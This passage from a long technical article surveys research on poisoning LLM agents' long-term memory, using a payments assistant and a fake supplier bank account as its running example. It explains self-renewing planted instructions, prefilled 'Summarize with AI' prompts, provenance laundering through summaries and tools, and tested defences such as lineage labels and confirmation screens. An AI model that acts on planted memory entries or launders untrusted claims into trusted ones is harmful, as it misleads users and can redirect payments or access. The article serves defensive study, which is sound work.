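These success rates are probably too high for false memories in general. The researchers wrote 200 cases and kept the 108 in which a false memory placed directly into OpenClaw changed its behaviour. Counting all the discarded cases as failures would lower OpenClaw's rate from 87.5% to about 47%. They also assumed that the email had reached the inbox, so the rates don't account for spam filters, and they didn't follow the memories over weeks of use.

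An attacker who can reach the agent more than once can spread an attack across several memory entries. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, an attack that leaves records of experience that each look harmless and do damage only in combination. A reviewer who reads entries one at a time could approve all of them.

### Entries that renew themselves

Many memory systems drop old text or let newer entries crowd it out, so a false entry might seem likely to fade. It can last much longer if the agent saves it again. An agent's memory after session j depends on its memory before the session and on what happened during it:

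Mⱼ₊₁ = F(Mⱼ, Cⱼ)

The content of an agent's session includes whatever the agent retrieved from memory, so the saving process can save an old entry a second time as though the agent had just learned it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, allows for effects that accumulate from session to session in this way.

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built an attack around this loop. The planted entry is an instruction to visit the attacker's web page before doing anything else. Each visit brings the attacker's text back into the session, and the agent saves a fresh copy to memory.

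The first test used a sliding-window memory, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. Ordinary injected instructions disappeared once the window was full, but the self-renewing instruction remained after more than 20 rounds. The second test used a retrieval memory with 3,000 entries, and the attack varied its wording to match many kinds of request. It left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections, and when the system retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were the attacker's. The agent had first gone through 300 tasks designed to lead it to the attacker's page, which is far more exposure than most agents would get.

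The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, but much less often when it stored summaries (about 12% for written reflections and 3% to 15% for condensed lessons). However, an instruction that survives summarising may look like a rule the agent worked out for itself, which makes it harder to recognise. The study tested only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, both built for speed and low cost.

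Deleting one copy of a false entry achieves little while other copies remain. The operator also has to block the web page it came from, or the agent may pick up the text again.

A claim can gain authority in a similar way without an attacker. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write down something the user said and later read the note back as trusted context. Suppose the user of the payments assistant remarks that a supplier has probably moved to account B, and the assistant saves the remark without "probably". When the user asks about the account a month later, the assistant reports that B is the one on file, and the user takes this as confirmation of their own guess.

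### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies are already trying to plant entries in AI assistants' memories. Microsoft described the practice in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* in February 2026 and called it AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Vendors offer free software for making these buttons and promote it as a way to get cited in AI answers.

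Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found more than 50 different prompts from 31 genuine companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The sample shows that the practice exists in many industries, but not how common it is on the web or how many people clicked the links.

Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared among the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source, but it gives no success rate for the prompts it found in circulation. It reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

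The four-channel map omits this route because Dash and colleagues assumed that an attacker can't send messages as the user. A prefilled link comes close to doing that. Even an assistant that saves only what its user tells it to save could accept the instruction, since it arrives in the user's own message. An operator should add the message box to the map and check whether a link can fill it in, and whether the user has to read and send the text before the assistant acts on it.

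There is much less evidence of actual harm than of attempts. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the case as one in which harm occurred, citing the real attempts Microsoft had tracked. The entry's AI-generated summary also gives the number of companies as over 50, which appears to be the number of prompts. Neither Microsoft nor the OECD identifies anyone who was harmed by following a poisoned recommendation, and Microsoft's examples of a misled finance chief and a bankrupt small business are hypothetical. Dash and colleagues cite two more cases, involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, both reported by security researchers.

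The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. Someone whose assistant recommends one supplier a little too often has no obvious reason to suspect a button they clicked weeks earlier.

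## Recording where each entry came from

The wording of an entry in the payments assistant's memory may not show who supplied the claim, so the system has to record the source when it creates the entry.

### What the record contains

Here is a possible record for the note that the assistant made from the supplier's email:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | External email to the shared mailbox | Decides how far to trust the entry |
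| Author or account | Sender's address, and whether the mail server could authenticate it | Helps to tell the supplier from someone using its name |
| Source document and version | Message number and a hash of the text | Leads back to the original and reveals later edits |
| Time | When the email arrived and when the assistant saved the note | Puts conflicting claims in order |
| Process that wrote it | Note-taking step, with model and prompt version | Finds other entries from a faulty process |
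| Parent entries | The stored email and the earlier note about account A | Passes labels and corrections on |
| Expiry | Recheck before the next payment, or after 30 days | Stops an old claim from standing forever |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Builders who want a ready-made vocabulary for provenance can start with PROV-DM, a web standard that Wang and colleagues also draw on.

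Software outside the model should fill in these fields from events it handles itself, such as an email arriving or a user clicking a confirmation button. If the model fills them in, it may label an email's claim as confirmed just because the email contains the words "confirmed by the user".

Parent entries are the hardest field to get right, because a model can draw on anything in its input. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that whatever writes a memory may list its sources incompletely, and that a note combining supported facts may not itself be supported. For example, an email names account B and a genuine invoice is due, but those facts don't support the note "pay this invoice to B".

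An entry can expire when a condition changes, as well as on a set date. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes agents that make mistakes even though their memories are accurate, because the reasons for an earlier verdict no longer hold. Recording those reasons and consulting them later was nearly as safe as rechecking everything, and took 37% fewer checks in the main test. This was true only to the extent that the system had recorded the reasons.

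Existing memory systems differ widely in the provenance they keep. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares its own design with others and reports that Hindsight links each fact to its source, Supermemory keeps the source passage, and Mastra keeps no provenance after it rewrites its notes.

### What a signature proves

To sign an entry, the writer combines its contents with a private key to produce a code, called a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, someone with the private key signed exactly this content and nobody has changed it since. A valid signature doesn't show that the content was true when it was signed.

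In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a memory system that signs each entry together with its provenance record. It also adds a hash of every entry to a log in which any change to an old record is detectable. Deleting an entry adds a deletion marker and leaves the old record in the log.

In a test against three scripted attacks, signatures alone stopped entries from a writer whose key the system didn't know. They didn't stop false content that came in through a legitimate route. They also didn't stop a false claim that the agent had summarised in its own words, because the agent's key had signed the summary. In the same way, the payments assistant would sign "supplier uses account B" even if the claim were false.

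Even a reliable link to its source does not show that an entry is true. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that its memory design can recover exactly the sources recorded for an entry, but the proof holds whether or not the entry is true.

### Passing labels on to a summary

A trust label shows how far the operator trusts the channel that delivered an entry, not whether the entry is true. Assigning a label becomes difficult when the agent writes a new entry from several old ones.

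Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, use six labels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Each claim in a new note gets at most the lowest label among the sources that support it. For a claim q and its sources o, the rule is

label(q) ≤ min { label(o) : o supports q }

Suppose the user has confirmed account A on screen, account B came from the email, and the assistant merges the two notes into "Supplier has moved from account A to account B." If the system gives the whole note one label, that label is "external", and the assistant can no longer rely on the note even to pay A. Labelling each claim separately gives a better result:

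| Claim in the summary | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier uses account A | User's confirmation | User-confirmed |
| The supplier uses account B | Email | External |
| Account A is out of date | Email | External |

The assistant can now pay A and has to ask before it pays B. But if it shortens the note to "use account B" and deletes the original entry for A, it loses a confirmed fact because of an unconfirmed email, without raising any label. The lowest-label rule doesn't prevent this, so the system should also keep the parent entries.

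Labelling by claim takes more work, because software has to match each claim to something definite, such as an account number or a file name. When several sources could match, Xu and colleagues keep them all and use the lowest label.

### Marking a whole session or tracking influence

The simplest way to label new notes is to mark everything the agent writes as untrusted once it has read anything from outside. This takes almost no computation and can't miss an outside source read during the session. But an assistant that opens the inbox every morning would mark nearly all its notes as untrusted, including those based on the user's own instructions. Staff would then have to confirm routine payments, and would probably start approving them without checking them.

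MemLineage instead tracks lineage, the part of provenance that links an entry to the earlier entries it came from. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced it. Trust runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse. With a threshold τ, the new entry's label is

trust(c) = max over parents p of [w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

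where the bracket is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Take a threshold of 0.3 and a note based on an email (trust 3) and a user's instruction (trust 0). If the email's weight is 0.8, the note gets a 3. If the system underestimates the email's influence at 0.2, the note gets a 0 and counts as fully trusted.

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights:

| Method | Extra cost | Main weakness |
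|---|---|---|
| Give weight 1 to everything the agent retrieved or received from a tool | Almost none | Marks notes that the source didn't influence |
| Ask a second model to score each parent's influence | One small-model call per new entry | Can miss influence, and an attacker can aim text at the second model |
| Measure how much attention the writing model paid to each parent | Access to the model's internals | Not available with most commercial models |

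Long chains of summaries make the threshold harder to choose. In one scripted test, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each summary, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary would lose the untrusted label, and Ouyang and Hou recommend 0.1 or less for chains of that length. If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the new entry as trusted. An operator can reverse this default, which causes more false alarms but seems worthwhile for payments.

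MemLineage stopped all three scripted attacks, but that test used the first method in the table, which is close to marking the whole session. The result therefore provides little evidence about finer tracking. In a small test with live models, an attack through a summarised document succeeded in 5 of 20 trials on GPT-5.3-Codex without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. On GPT-5.4 mini, it succeeded in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none of 10 with MemLineage.

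### Three ways to lose an untrusted origin

Provenance laundering is the loss or upgrading of an untrusted origin when someone summarises, copies or repeats the content. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three routes, which would look like this in the payments case:

- **The agent's own summary:** The assistant turns the email into "supplier uses account B", and the system records the assistant as the author.
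- **A trusted tool that repeats the claim:** The assistant passes the email to the company's accounting software, which returns the account number. The record now names the accounting software as the source.
- **Manufactured corroboration:** The attacker puts account B in an email, on a website and in a fake invoice, and the system counts three sources that agree.

Xu and colleagues tested the first route on six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks. In 96% to 100% of the resulting notes, outside content was recorded as the user's own history or something similar. Only 5% to 49% of the attacks led to the harmful action, so an operator who counted only successful attacks would have missed most of the mislabelled notes. The models are small and old, and their instructions didn't mention tracking sources, so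 current models with better instructions may mislabel fewer notes.

The lowest-label rule covers the second route if the system also applies it to tools, so that a tool's output gets the lowest label of any input to the call, however reliable the tool is. To guard against the third route, the system has to count the independent trusted sources that support a claim and ignore how often the claim appears.

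### Louck's case for fixing authority at the start

In Louck's design, TMA-NM, software sets what an entry may authorise when the entry is written, based on the channel it came through. Louck argues that a system shouldn't base this on the entry's wording or on links reconstructed afterwards, because an attacker can influence both. Neither an entry from outside nor anything derived from it can authorise an action with consequences unless at least two independent trusted sources support the value or the user approves the specific action.

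The argument assumes that the software identifies every channel correctly, and that attackers can't forge these labels and don't control how users give approval.

Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a small formal model can reach. The model had three memory slots and up to two sessions. When the system judged entries by content or by links derived from it, the checker found that the system could break the security rule by storing an outside claim, paraphrasing it and then acting on it. Switching off the labels set when an entry is written also broke the rule. With the full design, the rule held in all 3,270 reachable states. Another machine check showed that no single step can break the rule, and Louck argues by hand that this extends to any number of entries and sessions.

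In the formal model, paraphrasing changes an entry's text and links but not its origin. A real system has to enforce this each time an agent writes a new note from several sources, and the proof doesn't show that it will.

The experiments used eight models from six companies. The table gives the share of attacks that led to the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
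| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage, trusted by default | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had corroborated. On Mem0, a commonly used memory system that rewrites what it stores, TMA-NM cut attack success from 50% to zero and allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, as many as with no defence.

The test software supplied correct origin labels and the design blocks anything with an untrusted label, so the zeros show only that the rule works when the labels are right. The 47% for lineage also depends on an assumption, Louck's, that summarising breaks the link to the source. MemLineage keeps that link if it gives full weight to everything retrieved, so the result is stronger evidence against its trusted default than against lineage in general. Louck also tested an untrusted default, which stopped laundering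 by summary. However, 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded, and the system blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was inconclusive.

### The non-amplification firewall

Xu and colleagues built their system, PPMF, on the principle that a summary may preserve information but must not raise its authority. PPMF applies the lowest-label rule and then compares the resulting label with the risk of the proposed action. Reading a page needs only an external source, opening a saved workflow needs user history, and sending, deleting, paying or changing a password needs the user's confirmation. A label can rise only through a recorded approval for the same user, target and type of action.

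Without a defence, 93% of 30 synthetic attacks succeeded when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the notes. PPMF stopped all 30 and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. In a test on a local web server, where an attack counted as successful only if it changed something, PPMF stopped all 20 attacks and allowed all five legitimate actions. A filter that looked for suspicious content let 30% of those 20 attacks through and blocked all five legitimate actions.

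Xu and colleagues also deliberately damaged the records in 726 scenarios taken from recorded agent runs. When 20% of the provenance was missing, no attack got through, but the share of legitimate actions that succeeded fell to 81%. Forging 10% of the confirmations let about 9% of attacks through, and marking 10% of risky actions as harmless let about 11% through. Because forged confirmations can let attacks through, the confirmation log needs at least as much protection as the memory.

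### PerMIT and the confirmation screen

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted text from the agent that makes decisions. A separate model with no tools searches the untrusted memory, and the main agent receives only a reference number for the result. Before the text itself can reach the agent or a tool, a confirmation screen shows the exact value, its source and its intended use. Approval creates a new trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

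Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or one the user approved for that tool, exactly as displayed. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting point, user input and random choices but different untrusted content:

display(ρ₁) = display(ρ₂) ⟹ behaviour(ρ₁) = behaviour(ρ₂)

Hidden text can change the agent's behavior only by changing the confirmation screens or the decisions made on them.

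Both proofs assume that labels follow the source, that stored entries never change and that the screen shows the true value. The first also assumes that whoever approves a value intends it to be used with that tool. The proof checker Lean 4 verified both properties for a single user and runs of any length. The proofs don't show that a working product matches the formal model or cover PerMIT's scheme for sharing approvals between users.

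The tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted text has no effect until a later session. No attack succeeded when a language model decided what to approve. But even when the screen approved everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, so the benchmark hardly tested the quality of the decisions. Usefulness also fell somewhat. With GPT-5.4, the average score on ordinary tasks was about ten points below that of an undefended retrieval system, even when every approval decision was correct.

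An approval in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, but not an amount, a purpose or a date. Once the user approves account B for a £400 invoice, the assistant can use B again for a £40,000 payment. Louck's approvals cover one action with a fixed amount and expire after use, which is safer for payments but requires the user to confirm more often.

### When the trusted source is wrong

None of the three guarantees protects a user who mistypes a digit of account A and then confirms the number. TMA-NM allows the payment because no untrusted entry supports the number, and Louck acknowledges that values from users and trusted tools go through without a prompt. The user's confirmation meets PPMF's requirement. PerMIT accepts the number because the user typed it, and Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness".

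The same happens if A was correct when the user confirmed it but the supplier has since closed the account. The labels then favour the wrong answer, because the user confirmed the outdated number and the correct one came in an email.

A fraudster can also persuade the user to approve account B. Xu and colleagues exclude this from their main threat model, and it violates PerMIT's assumption about what an approval means. These systems can stop an email from authorising a payment on its own, but someone still has to find out which account is right.

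### Signs that the records are failing

An operator can check for most problems with simple searches of the store. Every summary should have parents, so if one has none, the process that wrote it has lost them. Other warning signs are parent numbers that match no entry and summaries that contain an account number found in none of their parents. Entries with any of these problems are the first to examine in a system that trusts entries by default when it finds no strong parent.

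The operator should also compare every derived claim's label with the lowest label among its sources. If the claim's label is higher, the log should contain an approval for that exact value and use. If the approval is missing, a mistake or an attack raised the label. Louck suggests watching for a sudden increase in trusted entries from one channel, and for accounts whose claimed origin no longer matches their authenticated identity.

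Notes with no source often date from before the system recorded sources, or come from a bulk import. Under a strict policy, the system refuses legitimate payments that depend on these notes, and staff may press for a rule that treats unknown sources as trusted. Asking a model to guess the source from the wording is no better. When Xu and colleagues tried this, a strict version blocked every legitimate action and a permissive one let 98% of attacks through. It is safer to leave these notes marked as unknown and have someone confirm the few that payments depend on.

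## Recording how certain each entry is

The payments assistant may know that account B came from an external email without knowing how likely B is to be correct. Each entry therefore also needs a confidence label, a mark showing how certain the stored claim is. A single score for this would merge three things:

- how reliable the source has been in the past
- how credible this claim is, given what else the company knows
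- how confidently someone worded it

A fraudster controls the wording and can exploit the supplier's good reputation by impersonating them. Making a false claim fit with what the company already knows is much harder.

### Grading account B

Intelligence analysts have graded sources and claims separately since the 1940s, using a system called the Admiralty code. They give each source a letter and each claim a number. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the grade definitions from a NATO standard of January 2003.

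| Letter | Source | Number | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record, and F is for a source nobody has used before. The number depends on how the claim fits with earlier information. The standard requires analysts to judge the two independently, so a claim nobody can assess gets B6 if it comes from a usually reliable source.

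Suppose the email about account B came from an address the company has never dealt with. The source gets an F. The claim probably gets a 4, because it conflicts with an established pattern of payments to account A. A strict reader might choose 5, the grade for claims that positively contradict earlier information, but suppliers do change banks, so the email is graded F4.

If the email came from an address the supplier has used for years, the grade would be B4. The sender's good record doesn't make this claim more consistent with other information, and a thief may have taken over the mailbox. If a clerk then calls the supplier on a number already on file and the supplier confirms the change, the 4 becomes a 1. It is often harder than in this case to tell whether two sources are independent. The email's confident tone affects neither the letter nor the number.

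F, the last grade for source reliability, and 6, the last grade for a claim's credibility, both mean "unknown". Software that converts the two scales to numbers from 1 to 6 and averages them would rank a new source (F) below one that has proved unreliable (E). It would also give A5 and E1 the same score, although A5 may be a rare mistake by a reliable source and E1 is a confirmed claim from an unreliable one.

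People find it hard to grade the source and the claim separately, and analysts tend to assign matching pairs such as A1 or B2. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people rated the trustworthiness of information that carried these codes. Their ratings depended more on the source's grade than on the claim's. Staff may likewise trust a doubtful claim because it carries a familiar supplier's name, so the operator should decide in advance what each combination of grades permits.

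### Kwon's access-control test

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested whether AI agents respond to the source of a stored claim or to its wording. In the main test, the agent controls access to company resources using four clearance levels: viewer, editor, admin and owner. It can grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory lists her as an admin, and the agent has no other information about her.

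Kwon put the false claim in the agent's input in seven wordings. The table gives the share of requests that the agent wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed ("a user states") | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
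| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% recurs because the mix of requests in the test determines the score of any agent that believes the claim. Such an agent grants whatever an admin may have and refuses requests that need an owner. When Kwon instead tested each level above viewer equally often, the figure became 67%, because an admin's clearance covers two of the three levels. These results are useful for comparing wordings on the same model, not for estimating how often a deployed agent would make this mistake.

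Naming a source made little difference except on Haiku, and a forged official source worked as well as a flat statement. Hedging the claim made a large difference on every model. Kwon also found that naming a source made little difference in a budget-approval task, but in that task "probably" and "rumor has it" had no effect on some models either.

A general tendency to grant requests would explain some of this. Kwon therefore reversed the test, so that Alice was an admin but the memory wrongly listed her as a viewer. The three models tested denied all her legitimate requests when the false claim was worded confidently.

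Some hedges had little effect. Four of the five models granted as many requests with "reportedly" as with a flat statement. In 18 of 19 such grants by Sonnet, its written reasoning mentioned that the clearance was unverified. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrongly granted only 5% of requests on average across three hearsay wordings. Current models may do even better, but only if the entry still contains the hedge when they read it.

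### How memory systems lose the doubt

Kwon then compared Mem0 and LangMem, two products that rewrite conversations as short standalone facts, with a store that keeps every message verbatim. The planted message was a casual remark that Alice had been promoted to admin the week before. Both products stored it as an unqualified fact in every trial, while the verbatim store never did.

This contrast partly reflects how the entries were scored. An entry counted as a flat fact if it contained no attribution, such as "said" or "user:". The verbatim store put "user:" in front of the message, so its entries could hardly be counted that way. The planted remarks were also casual but contained no hedges, such as "probably" or "I think", for the products to remove. The result mainly shows that the products left out who made the remark.

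A later test gives better evidence of lost hedges. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 ten hedged pieces of hearsay. Mem0 stored eight, and a rule-based checker flagged five of those. One rumour about Alice's access became a statement that she had been promoted, with an approximate date that wasn't in the rumour. The checker also flagged one of five confidently sourced control statements, so its count is approximate.

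Zep, a different kind of store, organises memories as a graph of dated facts. Across 12 test subjects, it never recorded a statement hedged with "probably" as plain fact, but it recorded rumours as fact for 11 of them and attributed claims as fact for all 12.

Storing the exact words doesn't protect an agent that ignores them. With the verbatim store, Sonnet made no unauthorised grants, but the other four models granted 72% of requests, the same share as with Mem0. That figure also depends on the mix of requests.

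For an assistant that reads business mail, lost hedges may be a smaller problem than wrong, invented or inferred claims. In Kwon's sample of memories written from Enron emails, 27 of the 29 bad memories contained such claims, and only two had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar limit. In conversations constructed to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 bad memories had lost a qualification. Kwon was the only person who labelled the email sample, and he agreed with his own earlier labels only 70% of the time, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

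### Warnings attached to an entry

If consolidation has removed the doubt from an entry, an operator might try to restore it with a warning. Kwon tested two warnings, a passive note that the clearance was unverified and an instruction not to trust the clearance and to escalate any decision that depended on it. Kwon also tested both on correct entries, where the agent should have decided without escalating.

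| Model | False entry, no warning: wrongly granted | False entry, "unverified": wrongly granted | False entry, distrust: wrongly granted | Correct entry, "unverified": needlessly escalated | Correct entry, distrust: needlessly escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
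| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The passive tag had no effect on two models. On the two Claude models, it stopped many wrong grants but also held up many correct ones. Its effect also varied between experiments. When the false entry came through Mem0, Sonnet wrongly granted 52% of requests despite the tag, the worst result of the five models.

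Kwon argues that a model can ignore a tag because the sentence beside it still sounds confident, while doubt written into the claim itself is harder to ignore. This seems plausible, but the tag "recorded but never verified" stopped almost every grant in the seven-wording test, so small changes in wording also matter. An operator who relies on a tag has to test that exact tag on the model in use.

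The distrust instruction stopped every wrong grant because it made the agent escalate every decision. It told the agent to escalate whenever a decision depended on memory, and memory was the agent's only evidence about Alice's clearance. In the payments case, the same instruction would leave staff to handle every invoice themselves.

Kwon got a much better result by giving the agent a company directory to check. Three models then denied the requests that Alice's real clearance didn't allow and granted the legitimate ones, with no escalations, even without the distrust instruction. The directory was always right in this test, but a real one may not be.

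### A promotion revoked in another session

Kwon also tested a case with no attacker. In each of four conversations, someone mentions early on that Alice is an admin, and then the conversation moves on. By the time the agent handles four requests from her, she is only a viewer.

When the same conversation included the news that her admin role had been revoked, both Mem0 and LangMem updated their entries, and the agent did not wrongly grant any of the 16 requests. When the revocation happened in a session the agent never saw, both products kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Sonnet made all of these decisions, and Kwon wrote the conversations, so the test shows how the error happens but not how common it is.

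Mem0's entry included an approximate date for the promotion, but that didn't prompt the agent to check. The date of an event doesn't show when anyone last confirmed that its result still held. The payments assistant has the same problem if a supplier tells one employee that account A is closing and the assistant only has notes from its work with a different employee.

### Storing a probability

Belief-based memory stores several possible conclusions with a probability for each. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to deal with self-reinforcing errors. For example, an agent whose connection to a service times out may store "the service failed" and never try again, so it never learns that the fault was temporary.

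In their system, an observation that supports a conclusion raises its probability p according to its strength Δ:

p_new = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

The cap of 0.99 prevents the system from becoming certain. If p is 0.5 and Δ is 0.5, one observation raises p to 0.75 and three raise it to about 0.94. Three copies of a fraudulent email could raise p just as much for account B, unless the strength score accounts for who sent them and whether they repeat each other. Liao and colleagues report that their system had the best average results of the memory systems they compared, on one benchmark of long conversations and another of tasks in a simulated environment.

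The probability attached to a memory entry isn't always the probability that the entry is true. *Memory as Belief* (2026), for example, describes a system that estimates how useful a memory will be for the current task. A false entry could score well if it often seems to help.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested when updating probabilities improves answers. On 385 questions about long conversations, updating made no real difference. The full system scored 36.8 for word overlap with the correct answers, and a version that kept only the newest value scored 36.3. The newest-value version did slightly better when a language model judged the answers. Most of the questions were about facts that didn't conflict, and the system treated every statement as equally reliable.

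Updating helped once statements had different reliabilities. Let r be the reliability of a report, from 0 to 1. If A and B are the only two candidates, Singh's rule works out as

odds of B after the report = odds of B before × r / (1 − r)

Suppose B starts at 10%. A report of B with r = 0.95 raises it to 68%, one with r = 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and one with r = 0.2 lowers it to about 3%. The last result is odd because a weak report of B counts as evidence for A. An operator could avoid this by ignoring reports with r below 0.5.

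Singh had a language model estimate r from the wording, so that "confirmed" raised it and "I think" lowered it. The test used 60 invented scenarios with contradictory or outdated statements. In the four realistic types, belief-based memory was right 100% of the time, compared with 67% for keeping the newest value and 90% for a language model that read every statement. In a fifth type, where the false statements were the confident ones, belief-based memory was always wrong and keeping the newest value was right 42% of the time. The 100% shows what the method can do when confidence is a good guide to truth, a condition that was built into the first four types and that a fraudster will try to break.

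### Why provenance sets the ceiling

Singh showed how easily an attacker can do so. False statements in an authoritative style, with words such as "confirmed" and "verified", got an average reliability of 0.96. Singh's remedy is to give each channel its own score and use the lower of the two:

r = min(provenance, content)

If external email has a provenance score of 0.2, the confident message about account B gets 0.2 no matter how its author words it. Hedging still lowers the score of a claim from a more trusted channel. If a user with a provenance score of 0.9 says "I think it's B", the claim might get 0.25.

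In a simulation, an attacker used a channel with a score of 0.2 to send up to 50 false reports against four trusted ones. None of the attacks changed the system's belief when the cap was applied, but a single confident report was enough without it. The protection held for channel scores up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, as the formula predicts. When r / (1 − r) exceeds 1, each repetition raises the odds, so enough of them will overcome any starting belief.

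The cap depends on correct provenance. Singh assigned the channel scores directly, so the simulation didn't test whether software could determine them. The attack succeeded every time the false claim passed through a trusted tool, unless the claim kept its original source's score.

The cap also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent accurate updates through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy on the contradiction tests fell from 100% to 54%. If a supplier really has changed banks, the cap makes the assistant keep using account A until someone checks. This is acceptable only if the conflict prompts a check, so the low-scoring claim has to stay visible.

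### What to store with each claim

The original wording should stay in the record even if the agent works from a summary. An operator can also tell the note-writing model to keep hedges and attributions. In Kwon's test, this instruction cut wrong grants based on hedged hearsay from 45% to 10%, and confident statements from authoritative sources remained usable.

Source and certainty should have their own fields. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote the same 60 claims in two forms, one giving source and certainty on labelled lines and the other giving them in brackets. A model then compressed each claim, along with several unrelated notes, to a total of 12 or 25 words. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt remained in 30% of the labelled versions and 14% of the bracketed ones. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it remained in 56% and 41%. Kwon published a prediction before repeating the test on Haiku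 with 60 new claims, and the difference was almost the same.

Labels helped, but on Haiku the doubt still disappeared from most entries. It is safer to keep these fields in a part of the record that the summarising model can't rewrite. Kwon's labels also worked worst when two sources disagreed, because there was only one line for the source. Accounts A and B should therefore have separate, linked records:

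| Field | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier uses account A | The supplier has moved to account B |
| Original wording | The user's instruction | The sentence from the email |
| Source | Company user | External email from a new address |
| Source reliability | B | F |
| Claim credibility | 1, because the supplier has acknowledged payments to A | 4 |
| True as of | Last acknowledged payment | Date of the email |
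| Last checked | Same date | Never |
| Who may raise the grade | Finance staff | Finance staff, after calling a number already on file |

The last field prevents the agent from raising the grades of its own notes. Software can lower a grade when a claim gets old or a conflicting one arrives, but repetition, confident wording or another summary should never raise it. Only a named person or an approved check should raise a grade, and the record should show who did it, when and on what evidence. If finance staff confirm account B by phone, its credibility becomes 1 and the assistant can use it. The email address stays at F until it has its own track record.

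## Filtering entries when they are stored and when they are retrieved

A filter can refuse an entry before the system stores it, or keep a stored entry out of the model's input when a question arrives. Karunanidhi tested both kinds of filter in *Utility Under Attack*, using Aegis, an open-source memory system that has both on by default. Aegis is Karunanidhi's own product, but neither filter did well in its standard settings, so the results probably aren't biased in Aegis's favour.

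### 360 plain false statements

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that places the evidence for each question among about 50 sessions of chat history. Aegis stored every exchange as a separate entry, roughly 250 per question. It then retrieved the 15 highest-scoring entries, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those alone or say that they didn't contain the answer. Without any attack, it answered 86% of the 500 questions correctly.

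For the attack, Karunanidhi sampled 120 questions and gave them to a language model with their true answers. For each question, the model generated a plausible false answer and three short exchanges asserting it. The resulting 360 entries read like ordinary conversation, reused the main words of their questions and contained no instructions. They made up 1.2% of the stored entries.

Accuracy on the 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries made up 20% of those retrieved, so all three reached the model almost every time.

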